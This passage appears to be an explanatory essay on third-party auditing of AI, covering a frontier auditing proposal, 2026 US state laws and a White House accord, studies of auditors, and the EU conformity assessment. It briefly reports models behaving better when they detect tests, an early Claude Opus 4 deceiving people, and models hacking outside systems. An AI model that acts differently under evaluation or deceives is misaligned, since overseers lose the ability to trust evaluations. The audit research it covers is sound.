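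"Frontier" systems are general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This definition keeps the number of auditees manageable, but it is relative. A model that could help someone plan a cyberattack drops out of the category once the best systems are more than a year ahead, even though it is still just as useful to an attacker.

The audits would cover four kinds of risk. People may deliberately misuse a system, for example to carry out cyberattacks. The system may behave in ways nobody intended, because it is unreliable or pursues the wrong goal. Outsiders may steal the model or its users' data. The fourth category, "emergent social phenomena", includes addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. For each kind of risk, the auditors would check the company's claims and then compare its practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry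 best practice.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. They argue that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. The incidents that Mascellino lists support this, because an auditor who examined only released products would have had no reason to look at the test environments.

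The proposal has 48 authors, some of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal. Not every author endorses every claim in the paper.

### Levels of assurance

A company can announce that it has passed an audit whether the auditor read a few documents or spent months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish such audits. The levels measure how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is.

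At level 1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At level 2, they receive more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. Level 3 goes further in the same direction. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

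Suppose a developer claims that only 40 employees can copy its most capable model. A level 1 auditor might read the security policy and accept the company's list of names. A level 2 auditor might also interview staff and compare the list with the access logs. A level 4 auditor would have to rule out that someone had altered the logs or kept a second copy on a machine the auditor never saw.

Audits at the two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and the proposal calls for governments, companies and philanthropists to fund research and trials. It recommends level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes level 1 as the best current practice, so most developers would only have to match what the most open ones already do. Even a level 2 audit would not protect the public from a company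 determined to mislead its auditor.

### Access and the life of a finding

The higher levels require access, which might cover the model's internal workings, details of its training, records of how the company divides its computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff, depending on the audit's scope. Companies fear that such access could leak trade secrets or help thieves. Proposed safeguards include showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. AI tools could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly, though the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

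Access has become more important for auditors because advanced models sometimes detect when they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test outputs will make it look safer than it is. Auditors with access can compare test results with records of ordinary use, which outsiders using only the public product cannot do.

A finding can also go out of date within days or weeks, since developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind every conclusion, and they want a conclusion to lapse automatically when one of its assumptions no longer holds. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, hold extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and monitor a product's behaviour continuously. The 2020 audit of pymetrics had no comparable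 expiry or follow-up, and it remained good publicity long after the auditors' evidence had aged.

### The company's right to correct errors

Companies would get a structured way to correct factual errors in an audit report, without gaining undue influence over its conclusions. This is fair to the company and useful to readers, because an outsider who has spent a few weeks with a complex system will get some things wrong.

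However, facts and conclusions can be hard to separate. Suppose an auditor sends a model 100 dangerous requests and finds that it refuses 70. The company replies that ten of the 30 requests the model had answered were harmless, which would raise the refusal rate to 70 out of 90, or about 78%. Whether a question about laboratory equipment, for example, is harmless is a judgement, but the company can present it as a factual correction. Auditors could publish their own figure alongside the company's objection. Under Northeastern University's contract with pymetrics, the company could similarly have its repairs described but could not have the original fault left out.

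Under the proposal, auditors and companies could publish a summary or a redacted report, so the public might not see the disputed passage. The board, the executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full text.

### Who audits, and who pays

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also want governments to set up an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

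The proposal is less definite about money, since it does not require that anyone other than the auditee pay for the audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and proposes an independent body that would accredit evaluators and provide funding.

By September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies had publicly called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, responded with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. They say no AI company should own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it or tie its pay to its findings. They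 also want each company to admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.

These conditions rule out paying evaluators a bonus for a good result, but evaluators on a fixed fee still face a subtler pressure because they hope for the next contract.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, questions whether the Forum's members are independent. The essay traces their funding largely to philanthropists and charities with ties to the AI industry, and describes staff who have moved between AI companies, funders and evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* argues that the employment check in the Forum's written independence standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so a company could offer an evaluator a well-paid post in the middle of an evaluation. Both essays are polemical,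 and a shared funder does not prove that anyone softened a finding. But the gaps in the standard are specific, and the waiting periods in *Frontier AI Auditing* would close some of them.

Bak-Coleman's most serious objection is that evaluators depend on being invited back. Even unpaid evaluators need access, and a company that disliked their report could refuse them access the next time. Rules about payment cannot solve this, but a law could if it required the company to admit an auditor chosen by someone else.

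### The state laws of 2026

Three American states passed laws on outside audits of AI in 2026. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes them. The coalition commented on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified in support of the California bills, so it is not a neutral observer.

Only the Illinois law, SB 315, requires audits. Developers of frontier models must have an independent outside audit every year, and the law sets rules for what access auditors get, how long companies keep the results and what they publish. Developers must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, update it every year, and issue a transparency report before releasing a new or modified frontier model.

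A developer that writes its own framework sets much of the standard it is audited against. If the auditors mainly check whether the company follows its framework, a company that promises less will find the audit easier to pass. Publishing the frameworks helps because readers can compare them and see which company promised less.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to write standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations", the bill's term for outside auditors. AB 1405 sets up a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Registration could keep out unqualified firms, but its effect on audits that companies did not request depends on how the state interprets "audit". Under a broad reading, a graduate student who repeats the Gender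 Shades test might face a charge of auditing without registration.

Virginia's HB 797 only requires a legislative commission to study and recommend how the state should license auditors. Legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

There is no federal equivalent yet. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, includes a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. Meanwhile, Illinois will have to enforce its own law, and New York City's experience with hiring software suggests that how well the law is enforced will matter as much as its wording.

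### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading because the administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The accord commits each company to four layers of control, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and use. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that people fix the problems the controls reveal. Third, the company partners with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are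 operating as intended". Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts.

The second and fourth layers address a weakness of internal audits: managers ignore the problems that staff find. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Such warnings would at least be harder to ignore if they went directly to an independent board committee.

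The third layer is weaker than it sounds because the auditor checks only whether controls operate as the company intended. If a company intends to review 1% of suspicious conversations and does so, the control passes, however many dangerous conversations it misses. The third layer doesn't require anyone to assess whether 1% is enough. The assessments also go to the board committee, while customers and the public have to rely on the company's account of the result.

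Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start".

The best-known criticism, made by Desai (2026) in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, is that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a firm that had helped design the controls, another could admit a hostile expert, and both would have kept their promise. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the quality of assessors' work.

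Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as Fortune discloses. The rules proposed in the article would favour firms like Schellman over university researchers and small non-profits, which are seldom accredited. The gap in the accord is still real, as the wording of the third layer shows. A second professional auditor made a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

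The market for audits is already developing. Desai describes a joint service from the American accountants' professional body and the AI Underwriting Company, in which accountants examine a company's controls and technical testers retest its AI agents every quarter. *Frontier AI Auditing* has two authors from the same underwriting company.

### What effective assessment would require

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights organisation, is more sceptical about building audits into policy. It accepts that outsiders can have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff and bring a wider range of expertise. But in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) it warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites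 New York City's hiring law as an example of a mandate too narrow to change much.

To avoid these failures, policymakers have to decide what an assessment is for before they require one. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (CDT, 2026) describes several obstacles they face. Evaluators often cannot build a test that reliably measures what they intend it to. They struggle to foresee how people will use or misuse a system in different settings. Experts also disagree about which risks matter most and how those risks would arise.

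These obstacles affect the 2026 measures unequally. California's working groups could make progress on test methods, which require expertise. But people disagree about which risks matter partly because they hold different values, and a working group of auditors and developers has no special authority to resolve that. The Illinois law settles the question for now by focusing on catastrophic risks.

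Access alone does not meet CDT's concerns either. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence. An evaluator working in the company's office without an agreed question to answer may form impressions that nobody else can check.

### Safety as the baseline

Audits of AI developers mostly assess safety and security, a narrower set of criteria than the five principles on which ethical guidelines had converged by 2021. Preventing harm was one of those principles, so a safety audit can count as an ethics-based audit, but audits of developers now largely leave out justice and autonomy.

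In 2023, Mökander and colleagues used a list of six kinds of risk from language models. The table compares that list with the two main American texts of 2026.

| Risk on the 2023 list | *Frontier AI Auditing* | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and stereotypes | Not among the four categories | Not mentioned |
| Leaks of private information | Theft of users' data | Not mentioned |
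| False or misleading information | Unreliable answers that harm people | Not mentioned |
| Malicious use | Covered | Cyber, biological and chemical threats |
| Unsafe reliance on human-like systems | Addiction and self-harm | Not mentioned |
| Automation and environmental harm | Not among the four categories | Not mentioned |

Neither the accord nor *Frontier AI Auditing* requires anyone to check for discrimination, but both leave room for such a check. The accord's list of threats is open-ended, so a company could add discrimination to it. *Frontier AI Auditing* lets auditors check compliance with applicable regulations, which may include laws against discrimination.

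Several ethical questions about these companies are not audited. These include whether a developer trained its model on writers' work without their consent, whether the model serves speakers of English much better than speakers of Yoruba, and whether a new data centre raises the neighbours' electricity bills. Audits also leave out whether a company should build a certain product at all, because an auditor who checks whether the controls work assumes that it should.

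There are reasonable arguments for the narrow baseline. A model that helped someone spread a disease could kill far more people than a biased summary of a job application could harm, and there are too few expert auditors to examine everything. Security is also easier to test, because an intruder either gets into a system or does not. The drawback is that companies tend to fix what auditors measure, as the Gender Shades auditors warned. If every yearly audit covers cyberattacks and none covers discrimination, managers are likely to assign staff to security rather than to reducing discrimination.

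The three-layer proposal offers a partial solution. Auditors of the provider could concentrate on catastrophic risks, while application auditors examine fairness in hiring, lending or medicine, where they can identify the people affected. This works only if somebody requires the application audits and the provider shares what it knows, but the Illinois law and the accord cover only the provider.

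### Audits completed so far

No one appears to have published the kind of full audit of a leading AI developer that Brundage and colleagues propose. They found at the start of 2026 that most outside assessments relied on public information and public products. Where a company did grant deeper access, it usually set the terms in a private contract and could influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors published. In September the Federation of American Scientists still complained that safety claims rested entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies had selected. That is true of most work that requires confidential information, but outsiders also test public products without permission. No audit under the Illinois law or the accord seems to have appeared either.

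Outsiders have completed many narrower assessments, usually of one model shortly before its release, but not all of these are audits. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes assessments that test a developer's conclusions about safety from those that only add expertise or staff to the developer's own work. In the second kind, outsiders help design and run tests but do not judge any claim, so there is no baseline or verdict. A company can still mention both kinds in the same announcement.

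In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its safety report for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had tested an early version of the model and advised against releasing it because it deceived people too readily. Anthropic released a later version and reported that it had largely corrected the problem. Apollo's published findings were about the early version, so the evidence that the correction worked came from Anthropic.

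## Evidence across many audits: participants, reporting and effects

Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 and the audits of AstraZeneca and pymetrics are single cases, which can't show how common a practice or problem is. Researchers have also put questions to auditors from many organisations and compared what followed from audits by journalists, academics, regulators and consultants.

### Who the auditors are

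Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, listed 438 people at 189 organisations who audited AI or did closely related work. They surveyed all 189 organisations and received 152 replies, but only 56 respondents had ever taken part in an audit, so the field was evidently small. Of those 56, 12 said they had audited their own employer's systems, 16 had worked as contractors and 11 had worked independently. People could choose more than one answer, so at least 17 chose none of these usual labels.

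The researchers also interviewed ten leading figures, including Frida Polli of pymetrics and Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA. Another interviewee, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, said AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point".

Costanza-Chock and colleagues made six recommendations. Lawmakers should require independent audits against clear standards, make organisations tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them, and require publication of the main findings. Auditors should consider harm that has already occurred and involve the people most likely to be harmed. Someone should also evaluate the auditors, and perhaps accredit them. New York City's law on hiring software, passed shortly before the paper appeared, contains weak versions of the first three, and California's planned register of auditors is a step towards the last.

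In *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) asked auditors in more detail how they worked. They invited 100 people to take part and interviewed 34 of them between April and August 2022. The interviewees came from 23 organisations in seven countries, including nine in the United States and six in Spain. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and five audited their own AI. More than half were start-ups.

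All the interviewees worked in the private sector, so the results provide little evidence about journalists or campaigners. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT was released. The researchers relied on what auditors told them and did not observe any audits, so the interviews are better evidence of what auditors found difficult than of what they achieved.

### Why clients ask for an audit

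Regulation was the motive mentioned most often, in 104 of 324 interview passages about motives, while reputation was mentioned in 69. These figures count passages, not clients, so one auditor who spoke at length could affect them considerably.

Much of the regulation did not yet apply. Auditors most often mentioned the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft, and many clients were preparing for it. One auditor doubted that the threat of regulation would change companies' behavior soon. Companies had made little visible effort to comply with Europe's data protection law, which had passed years earlier, and the auditor expected that they "will not feel the heat for several years".

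Companies worried about their reputation often asked for an audit after a public outcry. An auditor in Singapore said that clients who first feared regulators or the press soon found a better reason for an audit, because some of their models were not good enough to use. In other companies, one or two senior leaders cared about the subject and pushed for an audit. Auditors have some reason to describe their clients generously, and Schiff and colleagues did not interview the clients separately.

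If clients mainly want to satisfy regulators, the wording of the law will largely determine what auditors examine. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) adds that established audit firms, standards bodies and investors also shape how companies put the law into practice. For example, an auditor might end up checking compliance with a legal duty to treat people fairly by using a software product that calculates three fairness scores.

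### What happens during an audit

AI ethics audits have the same three stages as financial audits: planning, performing and reporting. Schiff and colleagues also found that the stages of the framework developed at Google matched practice fairly well, although the set of documents auditors produced usually differed from one audit to the next.

During planning, the auditor and the client agree on what to examine. Ten of the 23 organisations reviewed governance, five tested algorithms, four did both and four sold software for assessing AI. An audit could take a few weeks or more than a year. Auditors from outside firms often hoped an audit would lead to more work for the same client, and many interviewees said they might not be doing "true" auditing. Their doubts are reasonable, because research on financial audits described by Raji and colleagues found that auditors tended to do poorer work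 when a client seemed willing to buy other services from them later.

Auditors then mainly identified risks and tested models. They used questionnaires and scorecards to identify risks, but put less effort into measuring those risks and much less into reducing them. Their most common tests compared a model's results for different groups. Some auditors built an improved model and let the client choose between accuracy and fairness. This is useful, but it leaves no independent auditor to judge the new model.

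Testing also depended on the client's records. Many companies had no list of their models and could not say where their training data came from or who made a particular design choice. One auditor in the UK said clients were "nowhere near ready to perform audits". Auditors therefore spent much of their time persuading clients to create the records needed for an audit.

The audits concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability. Regulators emphasise these topics, and auditors have at least some technical methods for assessing them. If a council used software to decide which elderly residents should get a home visit, an auditor would probably check whether the software overlooks one ethnic group more than another, whether it protects medical data and whether staff can see the reasons for a score. The auditor would be less likely to ask whether residents want a visit that a computer has chosen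 for them, or whether a social worker has time to overrule it. Even the measurable topics were harder to assess than they first appeared. One auditor in Canada had planned to define fairness, measure it and declare each model fair or unfair, but abandoned the plan after reading more about the subject.

Auditors mostly talked to data scientists, engineers, executives and specialists in law or risk. Only a few sought out members of the general public or vulnerable groups for interviews. In the council's case, the auditor could complete the work without meeting a resident.

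### Reports and measures of success

Almost every audit ended in a technical report, but nearly all the reports were for the client alone. Publication was mostly hypothetical, and auditors did not control it. One auditor suggested that a client could edit an internal report into a version for its website. Readers of that version would not know what the client had removed.

Schiff and colleagues also asked auditors how they knew whether an audit had succeeded. Many had no specific measure, and several were surprised by the question. Some counted a finished report as a success. Others looked for a smaller gap between groups, and one described removing 20 features from a client's model to narrow it. An auditor in Spain was stricter, saying that success begins when the client carries out the recommendations.

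Auditors had difficulty going back to check whether systems had improved. One said that several of the systems her firm had audited were no longer in use. When the firm could return to a system, it could not simply reuse the previous year's measures because the field had changed so much. If an auditor uses different measures before and after an audit, nobody can tell whether the system has improved.

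Schiff and colleagues regard these weaknesses as signs of a young profession rather than failure. They credit auditors with turning vague rules into usable procedures and helping clients keep better records. They also found some progress on standards, as these auditors mentioned dozens of laws, standards and frameworks, while Costanza-Chock and colleagues had found very few. This optimistic reading was fair in 2022, when most of the laws were still to come. New York City's experience since then suggests that a law can produce more public reports without making them reliable or useful to the people affected.

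### Which audits lead to action

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) looked at what happened after audits. They collected 341 academic papers on auditing from 2018 to 2022 and reviewed reports and websites from auditors outside universities. They concluded that only some audits led to accountability, by which they mean consequences such as a redesigned product, a fine or a ban.

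Academic audits often had no clear result. Among papers that tested a product, model or algorithm, about a third of the abstracts mentioned bias but only 14% mentioned accountability. The researchers usually aimed to publish a paper and seldom demanded a specific change from a particular company. The table gives examples of Birhane and colleagues' findings for each type of auditor.

| Type of auditor | Example | What followed |
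|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup | A US government settlement made Facebook stop using one of its audience tools for housing advertisements |
| Campaign groups | The American Civil Liberties Union's case against benefit cuts in Idaho | A court stopped an algorithm from cutting support for people with developmental disabilities |
| Law firms | Foxglove, a British non-profit | The UK government stopped using an algorithm to sort visa applications |
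| Regulators | The UK's Information Commissioner | TikTok received a fine of £12.7 million for misusing children's data |
| Academics | An audit of 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset of labelled pictures | The dataset's creators withdrew it |
| Consultancies | Audits by ORCAA, Eticas and BABL AI | Mostly unclear or unpublished |

Birhane and colleagues judge that journalists had the most impact. They think it mattered less whether the auditor was an insider or an outsider than whether the audit named a target, made specific demands and had support from people who could act on it. Gender Shades is their main example of an academic audit with these qualities.

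The advice is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. The researchers chose two of the best-known outlets to represent journalism but collected hundreds of university papers, most of them little known. A sample of ordinary newspaper stories about algorithms might have looked much less impressive. Consultancies' work is usually confidential, so an unclear result could mean that nothing changed or that a client quietly fixed a serious fault. The researchers also counted press coverage as an impact, although it is a much weaker result than a court order.

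Several of the strongest examples also involved a lawsuit or a regulator. In Idaho, a court could order the state to stop, whatever the state thought of the evidence. These cases suggest that an audit achieves more when someone can enforce its findings, but they don't show how much the audit itself contributed.

The broad studies also have overlapping authors. Raji co-wrote both *Who Audits the Auditors?* and the comparison by Birhane and colleagues, as well as the framework developed at Google and the follow-up to Gender Shades. Her experience is a good reason to take the conclusions seriously, but these papers are not fully independent confirmation of one another.

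### What practitioners need from a finding

Studies from 2025 and 2026 look more closely at what happens inside an organisation after an auditor finds a fault. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked four people who evaluate AI for online retail to work with the results of an audit of a shopping chatbot. Three of the researchers worked at eBay.

The practitioners wanted to know what the auditors had tested as well as what had failed. They also wanted to repeat the same conversation after a fix. For example, if the chatbot recommends an unsafe heater for a child's bedroom and the auditors report only "unsafe advice", a developer can't check whether a fix worked. To run the test again, the developer needs the customer's exact messages, the product details and the version of the chatbot.

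The practitioners disagreed about which faults to address first. One would escalate privacy and fairness problems however rare, another began with the most frequent type of failure, and a third put severity before frequency. The same report could therefore lead to different repairs depending on who received it.

The audit records came from 71 students, who tried to make the chatbot fail both with and without AI tools. The tools suggested tests, assessed the answers and drafted reports. The average share of successful attempts was 14.2% with the tools and 4.0% without them. However, the students themselves decided whether an attempt had succeeded, and they usually agreed with the tools. When the tools flagged a failure, the students chose the same category 96% of the time, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unedited. They also rated 43% of the results as high or critical in severity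 when they used the tools, compared with 14% when they didn't.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that the higher success rate may partly reflect how students interpreted the answers. So a company that audits a chatbot by hand one year and with AI tools the next may report three times as many faults even though the chatbot has not changed. For a fair comparison, it would have to use the same tools both times or have someone reassess the old conversations.

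*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* reports the other recent test, of a framework that grades both an organisation's whole process for building a system and how well the system works. The researchers tried it on a private company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, interviewing 11 people in all.

The interviews revealed that the company had pursued its tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool wanted to know what happened to people after the tool's recommendations but had no way to find out. The audit came too late for the company, which had already abandoned its tool, so the researchers recommend starting audits while an organisation is still deciding whether to build anything.

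The researchers tested only part of the framework. They did not interview anyone in need of housing or collect the data and performance records needed to grade the systems' results. They also asked six experts for their opinions. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to such a review, because internal staff know the business better. Part of the research funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, a large accounting firm that might benefit from a market for AI assurance.

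A company can also require its own auditors to check what happened to their findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that internal auditors report each finding to managers and the board, follow up on the repair and ask for evidence before closing the case. They would also check separately whether a safeguard is well designed and whether people use it. For example, they could assess whether a rule that two managers must approve each release is sensible, then check the approval records to see whether both managers approved the last ten. This is still a proposal, but a company that followed it would produce much of the evidence missing from the cases above.

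### Evidence that an audit changed practice

The simplest evidence comes from measuring systems before and after an audit. Suppose ten companies sell software that looks for tumours in X-rays, and the software misses 12% of tumours in women before an audit and 7% a year after it. Some of this five-percentage-point improvement might have happened anyway because the companies had obtained better data.

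A comparison group helps to separate the two effects. If ten similar companies had no audit and their rate fell from 12% to 10%, the estimated effect of the audit is (12 − 7) − (12 − 10), or three points. This works only if both groups would have improved at the same pace without the audit. Companies that volunteer for an audit may already be trying harder than those that refuse, so the fairest method is to choose the audited group at random. A company with 40 AI systems could audit a random 20 this year and the other 20 next year. It would need to measure all 40 before each round.

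The second measurement should come several months after the audit, because an AI company might do its best work while the auditors are present. Raji and colleagues describe a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients noticed cleaner wards during inspection periods. Repeated audits of Facebook's advertising found continuing discrimination after the company had announced changes.

A third type of evidence is a traced decision, a record that connects a finding to the person who acted on it, the change they made and a new test of the system. It can show how an audit led to a change, which a comparison of averages cannot. In a well-known example, the press reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Costanza-Chock and colleagues mention this case as an exception, since companies seldom disclose what their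 own auditors find.

Without dated records, people can easily credit a change to the wrong cause. Birhane and colleagues write that HireVue announced it would stop analysing candidates' faces only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. The complaint might have prompted the decision, hastened it or just come before the announcement, but ORCAA's audit cannot have started the change, because it was already under way when ORCAA arrived.

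Other fields show that stronger evidence is possible. Raji and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial in which environmental audits were more accurate when auditors were paid from a common fund instead of by the firms they inspected. No comparable trial of AI audits appears to exist. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* states that a true test of its framework would be a long-term randomised study, but leaves this to later research. It also cites a review in which about two-thirds of the responsible AI tools came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

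### The seven cases compared

For the most capable models, the table describes the narrower assessments completed so far, not the full audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. The row on dialogue covers the review of Copenhagen's emergency call software.

| Case | Auditor | Payer | Access | Baseline | Affected people's part | Publication | Documented change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
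| Internal framework, Google | Employees outside the product team | The company | Staff, documents, data and unreleased models | The company's own principles | Recommended for the ethical review | Not required | None; no real audit reported |
| Commissioned audit, AstraZeneca | Unnamed professional services firm | AstraZeneca | Interviews and sampled documents | The company's own principles | None reported | Case study only; the firm's conclusions are private | More discussion and new procedures, but no known change to a system |
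| Cooperative audit, pymetrics | University researchers | pymetrics, through a grant | Code, documents, staff and one model's full data | The four-fifths rule | None reported | Findings, contract and budget | None |
| Uninvited audit, Gender Shades | Two researchers | Not the audited companies | The same as any customer's | Similar accuracy for all groups | No formal role, though the software had misclassified one of the auditors | Full results with company names | Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 points; the audit's share is uncertain |
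| Mandated audit, New York City | Outside auditor chosen by the employer | The employer | Hiring records or test data | Required calculations, with no pass mark | Notice before use | Summary on the employer's website | Some employers stopped using the tools; effect on applicants unknown |
| Dialogue, Copenhagen | About 30 people, including the system's owners | No payment from the call centre | Presentations and trial data, but not the model | EU ethics guidelines | Patient representatives took part | Issues and recommendations | None reported |
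| Developers of the most capable models | Outside evaluators | Varies; often the developer | Mostly public products, with some deeper access by contract | Mainly the developer's safety claims | None reported | Often partial | A revised Claude model followed Apollo's warning; Anthropic supplied the evidence of improvement |

Gender Shades has the best evidence that a product changed, even though its auditors had the least access. This doesn't mean that access is unhelpful. The auditors could buy the new versions and repeat the same test, whereas pymetrics's auditors had to delete their data when the project ended. Gender Shades doesn't meet the full standard either, because it lacks an earlier measurement for the companies it did not name.

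Among these audits, only the Copenhagen review is known to have included representatives of affected people in the discussion, and it did not report whether the call centre followed the advice. These cases do not yet show whether involving affected people makes an audit more effective.

Auditors could improve the evidence at modest cost by agreeing on a second test before they begin. A contract could require the company to store the test data securely for a year, record its response to each finding and let the same auditors run the second test. The auditors would then publish both sets of results, including any faults the company chose not to fix.

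## Checking compliance or reasoning together: the arguments tested

No study appears to have reviewed the same AI system with both a compliance-oriented audit, which checks fixed criteria, and a dialogic one, in which people reason through open questions. Anyone choosing between them therefore has to rely on arguments, and on how well those arguments fit the audits that companies, researchers and governments have carried out.

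### What fixed criteria make possible

Fixed criteria let people compare results. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu describe how the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms in Dutch government agencies. It used one published framework for all nine, covering governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. At least two auditors examined each agency, then reassessed it after giving it a chance to supply more documents. In March 2022, the court reported that three algorithms met the criteria and six did not. The auditors had chosen high-risk algorithms, so these results don't give a failure rate for the whole Dutch government. But ministers could see which agencies had to improve, which would have been hard to learn from nine separate discussions.

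Other cases mostly support this argument. The Gender Shades auditors could measure new versions of the same products, whereas the answers to AstraZeneca's open questions depended on who asked them. New York's audits all calculate the same ratio, but the figures are hard to compare because auditors choose different records. The rules therefore have to specify which data to use as well as the formula.

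Fixed criteria also make findings easier to enforce. A regulator can order a company to raise a ratio to 0.8, but an order to think more carefully about fairness would be difficult to enforce. Someone must still have the power to give the order. New York's law requires auditors to calculate a ratio but sets no minimum, and Copenhagen's call centre was free to ignore the experts who reviewed its software.

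Another advantage is that one auditor can replace another. In New York, the Comptroller's staff could recheck the city agency's reviews because the law specifies what an audit must contain. If another 30 experts had reviewed the Copenhagen software, they might have listed different problems, and nobody could have called either list wrong.

The most important argument is that a fixed rule can protect people who seldom take part in an audit, such as rejected job applicants, without anyone having to speak up. The pymetrics models had to satisfy the four-fifths rule whether or not applicants knew about it, whereas the Dutch bank discussed its suspicions about customers with no customers present. However, a rule protects only the people it covers. New York's rule doesn't cover age or disability, and the pymetrics check left out combined groups such as Black women.

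### The EU's conformity assessment

The most complete design for compliance-oriented review is the conformity assessment in the EU's AI Act. Before selling a "high-risk" system, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must establish that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan.

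For most of these uses, the provider assesses itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, sets out the steps. A company that makes CV-sorting software would:

1. verify that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products, meets the Act's rules;
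2. examine the software's technical documentation to assess whether the software meets the requirements;
3. verify that the way it developed the software, and its plan for monitoring the software after sale, match the documentation.

The annex does not require the people who do this to be independent of those who built the software, so it is less strict on this point than the internal framework developed at Google.

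The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as software that identifies people from a distance. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of these systems can choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied official technical standards or, where available, substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a "notified body", an outside organisation approved by a national authority. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the documentation and the quality management system, and continues to monitor the latter. AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, goes through the existing assessment for those products.

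Two provisions address weaknesses of earlier audits. A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, so it can't rely on an old result indefinitely the way pymetrics could. The Commission may also extend outside assessment to uses such as hiring and credit, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

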